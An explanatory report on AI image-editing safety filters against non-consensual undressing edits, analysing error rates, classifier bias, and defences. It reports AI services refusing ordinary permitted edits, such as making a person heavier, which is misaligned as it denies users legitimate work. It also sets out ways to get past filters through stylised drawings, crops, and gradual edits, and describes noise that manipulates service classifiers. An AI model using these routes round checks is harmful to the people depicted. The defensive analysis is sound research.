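The effect of a 1% error rate depends on how many requests are abusive. Suppose a service receives one million edits, of which 0.1% are malicious. Its filter catches 97% of the malicious edits and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. The 97% catch rate is close to the 96.1% that OpenAI measured for Images 2.0 on adversarial prompts.

malicious edits refused = 1,000 × 97% = 970

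benign edits refused = 999,000 × 1% = 9,990

precision = 970 / (970 + 9,990) ≈ 8.9%

About ten of every eleven refusals are mistakes, although the filter is right about 99% of the time. Now take a service where 60% of requests seek to undress someone, roughly the share in AI Forensics' log from Hugging Face. The same filter gives very different results:

malicious edits refused = 600,000 × 97% = 582,000

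benign edits refused = 400,000 × 1% = 4,000

precision = 582,000 / (582,000 + 4,000) ≈ 99.3%

The two services should therefore not use the same threshold. Suppose a looser setting catches only 90% of malicious edits but wrongly flags just 0.2% of benign ones. (The looser setting is invented, like the 0.1% share.)

| Effect of the looser setting, per million edits | 0.1% malicious | 60% malicious |
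| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong refusals avoided | 7,992 | 3,200 |
| Further malicious edits allowed | 70 | 42,000 |
| Wrong refusals avoided per further malicious edit | 114 | 0.08 |

The first service should loosen its filter only if its operators think one abusive edit is less than 114 times as bad as one wrong refusal. The second should do so only if a wrong refusal is far worse than an abusive edit, and nobody argues that it is.

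A provider can also use different thresholds within one service. Abusive requests are presumably rare among edits that change only the background and much more common among edits that change a person's clothes, so the filter can be stricter with clothing edits. It is harder to decide whether new accounts should face a stricter threshold than accounts with years of ordinary use, because an abuser may have either kind.

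### Who gets refused

Wrong refusals would be easier to accept if they were spread evenly. Nudity classifiers make more of them for women.

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three classifiers, including Stable Diffusion's safety filter, on photos that contained no sexual material, so every flag was a mistake. All three flagged women more often than men, and on one collection of web photos the widest gap was 17.9 percentage points. Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. The researchers found that women's faces were among the parts of the pictures that had led to the mistakes, so even a portrait that shows no bare skin may raise a classifier's score.

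*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) found a similar pattern with the Stable Diffusion filter. Women made up 35.04% of the original images but 51.61% of the "unsafe" labels. The two studies share some annotated photos, so they are only partly independent evidence.

The evidence here does not support the common assumption that nudity filters refuse images of people with darker skin more often. Leu and colleagues found more false positives for people with lighter skin, and *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* also reports that lighter skin was over-represented among images labelled unsafe. The face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues studied more often failed to block nude images of dark-skinned people, though the numbers were small. Both results would make sense if the classifiers recognise bare light skin more readily, because they would then wrongly flag more images of light-skinned people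 and miss more nude images of dark-skinned people. Age estimates are a separate source of error, since a service may refuse images of adults whom it mistakes for children.

Photos of younger people also produced more false positives in the audit. This is awkward for providers, because most services deliberately filter photos of young-looking people more cautiously.

Swimwear sellers have reason to worry that filters will refuse their ordinary edits. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) scored the images in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train image classifiers, for sexual content. The class "bikini, two-piece" had a mean score of 0.859 out of 1. Part of that score was warranted, because the class contained 24 confirmed voyeur pictures and the score counted "sexy" images as well as pornography. But a filter that blocked high-scoring images would also block most of a swimwear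 catalogue. No study appears to have measured how often sellers' edits fail.

Patients could have similar trouble. For The Guardian's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photos through moderation tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. One was a US National Cancer Institute picture demonstrating a breast examination. Google's tool gave it the highest score for "raciness", Microsoft's classified it as sexually explicit with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it explicit nudity. Microsoft's tool also classified a pregnant belly as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence.

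One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then photographed himself. Microsoft's tool rated his bare chest below 22% for raciness, but 97% once he put on a bra, and 99% when someone held the bra beside him. The tool had apparently learned to treat the bra as sexual, even though wearing it covered more of his skin. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer replied that initial results did not suggest more false positives for women than for men.

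Artists who work with the nude face much the same problem. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artistic nudes, and two wrongly flagged pictures of women significantly more often than pictures of men. The three also differed in which pictures they flagged, so an artist's chances of being refused depend on which classifier a service uses.

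All these studies tested standalone classifiers, most of them older than the safety reasoning models OpenAI now uses. A model that reads a policy may make fewer such mistakes, or it may have learned the same associations from the same kind of images. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI and Google have not published figures on wrong refusals by sex, age or skin tone. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), which used a nudity detector to compare generated images of men and women, still warns that such detectors may flag women more often.

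### What users complain about

The developer who complained about OpenAI's filter in *API Issue* had asked for an image of a television aerobics class led by two women in black leotards and gothic make-up, and had described the scene as non-sexual. OpenAI's system generated the image but then blocked it as "sexual", while ChatGPT accepted the same text. Another developer in the thread had trouble with "a woman getting ready for a party" and with two women whispering secrets to each other. A third had not experienced the problem.

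These requests were harmless and the users got no image, but none of them involved an uploaded photo. It also isn't certain that the filter was wrong. The developers never saw the blocked pictures, and the model may have drawn something more sexual than they asked for, as the first developer acknowledged.

The documented complaint about Gemini is that Vertex AI blocked a picture that Google's own app accepted. Adobe's Firefly refused to smooth wrinkled shirts in a user's family photos because Adobe refused all edits of children, not because a classifier made a mistake. A service can refuse a parent's ordinary edit because of a filter's mistake or a deliberately broad rule, and the error message may not show which.

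Complaints like these show that wrong refusals happen, but not how often. People who get the picture they wanted don't usually write about it on a forum, and many who are refused probably try another tool.

OpenAI has admitted that some refusals were mistakes. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang wrote that OpenAI's model used to refuse requests to make a person in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian. The company had no clear guidelines for such requests, and refusing them implied that being heavy or looking Asian was inherently offensive. It dropped these refusals in March 2025 as part of a wider move away from blanket bans.

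Jang presents this as a change of mind about what users need. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests there may have been other motives, including competition from xAI, whose Grok 3 had almost no restrictions on images, and political pressure in the United States against content moderation. These motives could all have played a part, but none of them makes the old refusals more sensible.

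### How many wrong refusals are acceptable

People who want fewer refusals argue that the downsides of refusing are easy to overlook, because a refused edit produces nothing for anyone to see, while an abusive image has a victim and may become news. Jang adds that AI developers rarely consider the harm done by inaction, and quotes a colleague's remark that the safest model would refuse everything.

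Errors are unevenly distributed among users, which strengthens this argument. A classifier that misjudges a photo will usually misjudge it again. An average error rate of 1% could mean 0.2% for 96 users in 100 and about 20% for the other four, who might be a swimwear seller, a breast cancer patient, a dancer and a photographer of new mothers. These users may start to censor themselves. Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of pregnancy and breastfeeding, told The Guardian that she covered nipples in her pictures because she feared losing her Instagram account. An image editor that suspends accounts after repeated refusals could have the same effect.

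A wrong refusal, though, usually does much less damage than an undressing edit. Someone who can't brighten a photo in ChatGPT can do it in ordinary software within a minute. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) warned after the March 2025 launch that a less censored and more powerful image tool would worsen fears about deepfakes. The services also failed to block many harmful edits in Lee and colleagues' tests, so a general loosening would further weaken protection that is already weak.

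For undressing edits, the second argument is stronger. Preventing one such image justifies making ten people use another tool, and the first worked example has about that ratio. But this holds only for refusals that help catch abuse. Refusing to make someone heavier prevented no undressing edits, and refusing to crop a breast-examination photo doesn't prevent any either. A provider can remove these errors without losing any protection.

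The last few points of recall also require the most mistaken refusals. In the example, the stricter setting refuses 114 more ordinary edits for every further malicious edit it stops. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is acceptable, especially if most of the refusals fall on the same few users. They can't settle the disagreement for a real service, because providers don't publish the numbers.

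### Ways to refuse fewer people

The most promising remedy is to compare the result with the upload, as described earlier, and judge what the edit changed rather than how much skin is visible. This can reduce both kinds of error at once. The combined check of photo and instruction that OpenAI lists for Images 2.5 is a step towards this approach, but OpenAI hasn't reported whether it reduced wrong refusals.

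A second check also helps when abuse is rare. In the first example, a slower, more accurate model could review only the 10,960 edits that the filter flags out of a million. If it cleared 90% of the incorrect flags and 2% of the correct ones (these rates are also invented), the service would refuse about 1,000 ordinary edits instead of 9,990 and let through about 19 more malicious ones. This is a much better trade-off than the looser threshold, which let through 70 more.

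Clearer refusal messages would save people time even if services refused just as many edits. The hosted Qwen service returned "Error code: 404", which normally means that a web page doesn't exist. OpenAI's message in *API Issue* was better, because it named the category and the stage of the block and gave a reference number for support. A parent would benefit from knowing that a service refuses all photos of children, since rewording the request won't help. Naming the rule is usually enough for an honest user, and revealing the exact score or the offending word would also show an abuser what to change.

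Some developers propose repairing an unsafe picture instead of refusing it. *SafeEditor* (2025) describes a model that edits an unsafe result for up to three rounds until it is acceptable. It reports false-positive rates between 0% and 0.35% on three sets of test prompts, lower than those of the input and output filters in the comparison. The rates are lower partly because a harmless picture counts as wrongly refused only if it still fails after the third round. Harmless pictures that were altered and then accepted are not counted, though their users may object to the changes. The method also suits invented scenes better than photos of real people. If someone asks to undress a colleague, putting her in a different outfit still changes her clothes without her consent, while refusing the request leaves her photo unchanged.

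Appeals are the remaining option. OpenAI invites users in its error message to contact support if they think a refusal is wrong, but the developer in *API Issue* didn't, expecting a bot that would take no action. Staff could not review every refusal at this scale. If 2% of the wrongly refused users in the first example appealed, staff would have about 200 cases per million edits, plus appeals from abusers, and would need to look at private and sometimes intimate photos. A reviewer can decide whether cropping a medical picture sexualises the patient, but can't confirm from a photo that its subject agreed to a nude edit. Appeals would therefore help the swimwear seller and the patient much more than the woman who wants a nude picture of herself.

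## Why changing the look or framing of a photo can weaken the check

Wrong refusals often happen because a classifier relies on a picture's appearance, and abuse can get past the check for the same reason. The check may miss a person who no longer looks photographed, a body that is only partly in the frame, or a sexual change that builds up over several edits. A provider can make each of these misses less likely, but usually only by keeping more of its users' photos or refusing more of their requests.

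### Drawings of real people

If a service turns the portrait of the colleague in the winter coat into a pencil drawing, her co-workers would still recognise her, but a classifier like OpenAI's from March 2025 should label the drawing "no photorealistic person". A rule that covers only photorealistic people would then no longer protect her. A more accurate classifier would not fix this, because the label is correct.

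Newer models may make this weakness worse, because they preserve a person's likeness better when the style changes. OpenAI says in its Images 2.5 card that users can change a picture's style or composition while keeping more of its details.

Whether a sexual drawing of an identifiable person should count as a sexualised edit depends on why such edits are wrong. If the harm lies in using a person's likeness without consent, as Qiwei et al. argue, a nude drawing wrongs that person even if nobody mistakes it for a photo.

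One objection to protecting drawn figures is that cartoonists have long drawn politicians naked to mock them. A more practical objection is that the service has some reason to think a real person is shown when an image looks like a photo, but not when it looks like a drawing. A rule that protected every drawn figure would ban all sexual drawings, including those of invented characters.

A service can avoid this by refusing a sexual result in any style when the upload shows a photorealistic person, as suggested earlier for nude oil paintings. This protects the colleague only while the service still has her photo. It also stops a cartoonist from using the service to turn a photo of a minister into a sexual cartoon, though he could still draw her by hand.

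The EU ban covers realistic images, so an obvious drawing probably falls outside it. The US Take It Down Act covers a computer-made image only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic one. OpenAI's consent rule of July 2025 is broader than either law because it makes no exception for style. X's January 2026 rule about "images of real people" may or may not cover drawings.

### Cropped photos and combined pictures

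Changing a photo's look or framing can make an image classifier less reliable, so a service shouldn't rely on a single check of the upload. It can also refuse requests for sexualised edits of any uploaded photo, whether or not it detects a real person, and check the finished image before releasing it. Repeated attempts after a refusal can be flagged for account review.

The person may still be identifiable, including in law. According to Qiwei and colleagues' summary of the Take It Down Act, a distinguishing feature such as a tattoo can be enough to make someone identifiable.

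A service can't treat cropping itself as suspicious, because it is one of the ordinary edits that Yang and colleagues tested. A better defence is to train the detector on partial figures, though the service would then probably wrongly refuse more close-ups, such as a physiotherapist's photo of a hip.

A service cannot check an image that someone makes by combining pictures elsewhere. A portrait with a new background and a picture of an invented body, made on a service that allows nudity, may each be harmless, but someone can join them in ordinary software to produce an abusive image. To prevent this, a provider would have to refuse many harmless portraits or all nudity, and an abuser could still find a body somewhere else.

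### Changes spread over several edits

A series of small edits can add up to a large sexual change. Suppose a service scores each edit from 0 to 1 for how much it sexualises the person, and blocks any edit that scores above 0.5. The scores below, which are invented, are for four edits in one conversation.

| Edit | Change from the previous version | Change from the first upload |
| --- | --- | --- |
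| First | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Fourth | 0.15 | 0.60 |

A check that compares each picture only with the previous version allows all four edits, but one that compares each picture with the first upload blocks the last edit. The second check doesn't penalise a user just for making many edits, because forty changes to the lighting and background don't alter the person's clothes.

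If someone later uploads a partly altered picture as a new image, the service has to recognise it or restart the comparison from the altered version.

### What a service can remember

The defences differ in how much they cover and in what they cost ordinary users.

| Defence | Drawings | Crops and combined pictures | Gradual change | Main costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output check | Detects drawn nudity if the policy covers it | Can detect a bare torso, but not a later combination | Catches a result that is explicit in itself | Wrongly refuses some art and medical pictures |
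| Comparison with the first upload | Shows that the drawing began as a photo | Can restore missing context if the crop was made in the service | Measures the total change | Provider keeps the original photo |
| Memory across a session | Links a drawing to an earlier photo | Links pieces made in the same session | Shows the direction of the edits | Provider keeps requests and intermediate pictures |
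| Account review | Finds repeated attempts | Finds repeated attempts | Finds attempts over several sessions | Staff may see private photos; mistaken suspensions |
| Provenance marks | Can show that an AI tool made the drawing | May help trace a piece afterwards | Can flag a returning picture | Records may link pictures to users |

Most evidence about remembering earlier requests comes from text services, where a user can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compares keeping a user's most recent requests with keeping up to 30 of the most suspicious ones. The second design, which gives the saved requests to a model along with each new one, worked better when a user also sent many harmless requests. An image service could keep the first upload and a few suspicious edits instead of the entire history, which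 would also be better for privacy.

Memory can also reduce wrong refusals. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested monitors on cyberattacks hidden among 100 times as many harmless conversations. To catch 85% of the attacks, a monitor with memory had to interrupt 4.30% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.01% for an ordinary monitor.

A rate of 4.30% would still be high for a photo editor. The monitor with memory could also need about 25 harmful steps to detect an attack, but a single undressing edit is enough to harm someone. If results for images were similar, memory would be useful alongside the output check but would not replace it well.

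Keeping a record of each account's earlier requests fails when an abuser uses several accounts. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a defence for text that compares each request with earlier requests from all users, without relying on user or session identifiers. A version for photos would probably have to store a fingerprint of every upload. It wouldn't need users' names, but it would reveal when two people had edited the same picture, which is often innocent, such as when parents brighten the same class photo.

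OpenAI reports that it has expanded its monitoring during and after use, but it does not say in the Images 2.5 card whether the system remembers earlier edits. It also says that it now bases its evaluations more on the harm that results in real use and less on whether content matches a list of categories. That approach suits gradual edits, where the harm lies in the final result.

### Provenance marks

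Provenance marks record where a picture came from. OpenAI uses two kinds in ChatGPT Images 2.5, one of which is C2PA, an industry standard for signed metadata. The software that creates or edits a picture attaches a record of what it did and signs it together with a hash, a short code computed from the pixels. If someone later changes the pixels, the code no longer matches. The record is easy to remove because it is stored alongside the picture.

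The other is SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark. It is embedded in the picture itself, so it is meant to survive cropping and filters, but only a special detector can read it. OpenAI adds it to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface. The company acknowledges that there is "no single solution to provenance".

These marks could help when a stylised or partly edited picture returns as a new upload. Detecting the watermark would show that an AI tool had probably made or changed the picture, so the service could check it more carefully. But a mark alone is a weak reason for suspicion, because billions of harmless AI images may carry one. To recover the original photo, the provider would also need its own record linking each result to the upload it came from. That record would be sensitive, and keeping it only briefly would limit both the privacy risk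 and the protection.

Once an image is public, a label could make things worse if a platform leaves an abusive picture online because its maker disclosed the use of AI. Qiwei and colleagues cite a decision in which Meta's Oversight Board found a label inappropriate because the harm came from people sharing and viewing the images. The researchers recommend that platforms use detection privately, to decide what to suppress or send for review.

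### The move to open-weight models

These defences don't apply to people who run open-weight models on their own computers, and restrictions on one site can move material to another. Qiwei and colleagues report that when Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people's likenesses, the models moved to Hugging Face. They recommend restricting access to new models that are especially good at preserving a person's identity or filling in part of a photo. This would slow the spread of new tools, but it would also hinder open research somewhat and would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

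They argue that imperfect protection still helps because it makes misuse harder. Teenagers and former partners account for much of the harassment, and many of them lack the skill to get around a defence. This is a good reason to keep checks on popular services, but it is less convincing where unfiltered editors are available in a browser, because switching to one takes no technical skill.

### Protecting a photo with invisible noise

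People can also try to protect a photo before posting it. They use software that adds small changes to the pixels, too faint for most viewers to notice, to make a later edit fail. If *x* is the original photo and *δ* the added noise, the protected photo is:

*x*′ = *x* + *δ*, with no colour value changed by more than *ε*

Colour values run from 0 to 255, and researchers often set *ε* at 16 or less. A larger limit usually protects better but makes the noise easier to see.

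In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei and colleagues tested four such methods against undressing edits. Earlier tests had mostly used harmless edits that leave the body unchanged, such as replacing the background of a head-and-shoulders portrait.

The researchers used an older open-weight model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, to redraw the masked part of their 648 synthetic pictures. Their sexualisation score *S*, which combines detected body parts with exposed skin, runs from 0 to 2, and they converted it into a protection score:

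protection = 1 − *S* / 2

A score of 1 means the detectors found no sexualisation. These are the scores when each method had prepared its noise for a mask covering exactly the person's body:

| Method | Edit uses exactly that mask | Edit uses a slightly larger mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 0.489 | 0.146 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.328 | 0.174 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.420 | 0.372 |
| AdvPaint | 0.951 | 0.739 |
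| DiffVax | 0.641 | 0.159 |

Only AdvPaint protected people well, and only when the mask used to protect the photo exactly matched the mask used to edit it. Its score fell to 0.283 with the largest mask in the test. A person posting a photo can't know which mask somebody will use later, and common editing software enlarges and softens masks by default. With the exact mask, DiffVax did somewhat better than no protection, but its noise was plainly visible.

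With the exact mask, PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard scored worse than no protection. The noise can interfere with the nudity and skin detectors, so these scores may not mean that the edits were more sexual. The audit also used only one old model, and Qiwei and colleagues expect the methods to do worse on newer ones, since this kind of noise tends to work only on the model it was made for.

The audit also casts doubt on earlier claims that the noise worked. Researchers had often measured how much the noise changed the edited picture, pixel by pixel. One common measure of this kind had almost no correlation with protection from nudity (*r* = −0.16), because an edit can differ greatly from the unprotected version and still show the person naked.

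### VETO and MIRAGE

A newer method targets current open-weight editors, which consult the uploaded photo repeatedly while they draw the result. At each step, the editor gives more weight to the parts of the photo it needs, such as the eyes when it is drawing a face. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, designed noise that spreads this weight across the photo, so the editor can't pick out the details it needs. They measure the spread with entropy, where *a* is the weight on each part:

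*H* = −Σ *a* log *a*

For a photo divided into four parts, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.17. Four equal weights of 0.25 give about 1.39, the highest possible value. (The real method also increases the total weight on the photo.)

On 300 editing tasks, VETO reduced the success rate of the FLUX.2 editor from 81% to 3.33%, according to an AI judge. Stronger noise reduced the rate for a second editor, FIBO-Edit, from 58% to 10%. The FLUX.2 noise also worked without adjustment on several variants of that model, which matters because people often run modified versions.

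However, the benchmark covers general editing, defamation and graphic violence, and has no category for undressing. Ordinary image processing also weakened the protection. With VETO's faintest noise, FLUX.2's edits succeeded at 96% of the unprotected rate after cropping and 99% after JPEG compression. A sturdier version with more noise reduced these figures to 30% and 49%. When Grebe and colleagues imitated a social network's processing, edits of photos with the sturdier protection still succeeded at 55% of the unprotected rate.

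VETO requires access to the editing model, so it can't be tuned directly to a closed service such as ChatGPT. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the service's own safety checks. It adds noise that makes a harmless photo resemble forbidden content to a classifier, so the service refuses to edit the photo whatever the user asks for.

In tests with GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine, each service refused more than 88% of protected photos. The older noise methods mostly failed in these tests. MIRAGE also withstood ordinary image processing better than VETO, and the lowest refusal rate after any such change was about 72%. An abuser with suitable software and some expertise could remove much of the protection, though the result would sometimes look less like the person.

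MIRAGE deliberately causes false positives. The owner of a protected photo can't use these services to brighten it, and a friend who tries might get refusals that count against his account. Providers also have good reason to correct a classifier that flags a family portrait as pornography, which could remove the protection. Nasery and colleagues note that services can change their moderation without notice, and their final results date from 10 June 2026.

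Such noise has to be added before an abuser saves the photo, so it can't protect pictures already online or ones that other people post. VETO also took about 70 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, which is more powerful than most people have at home.
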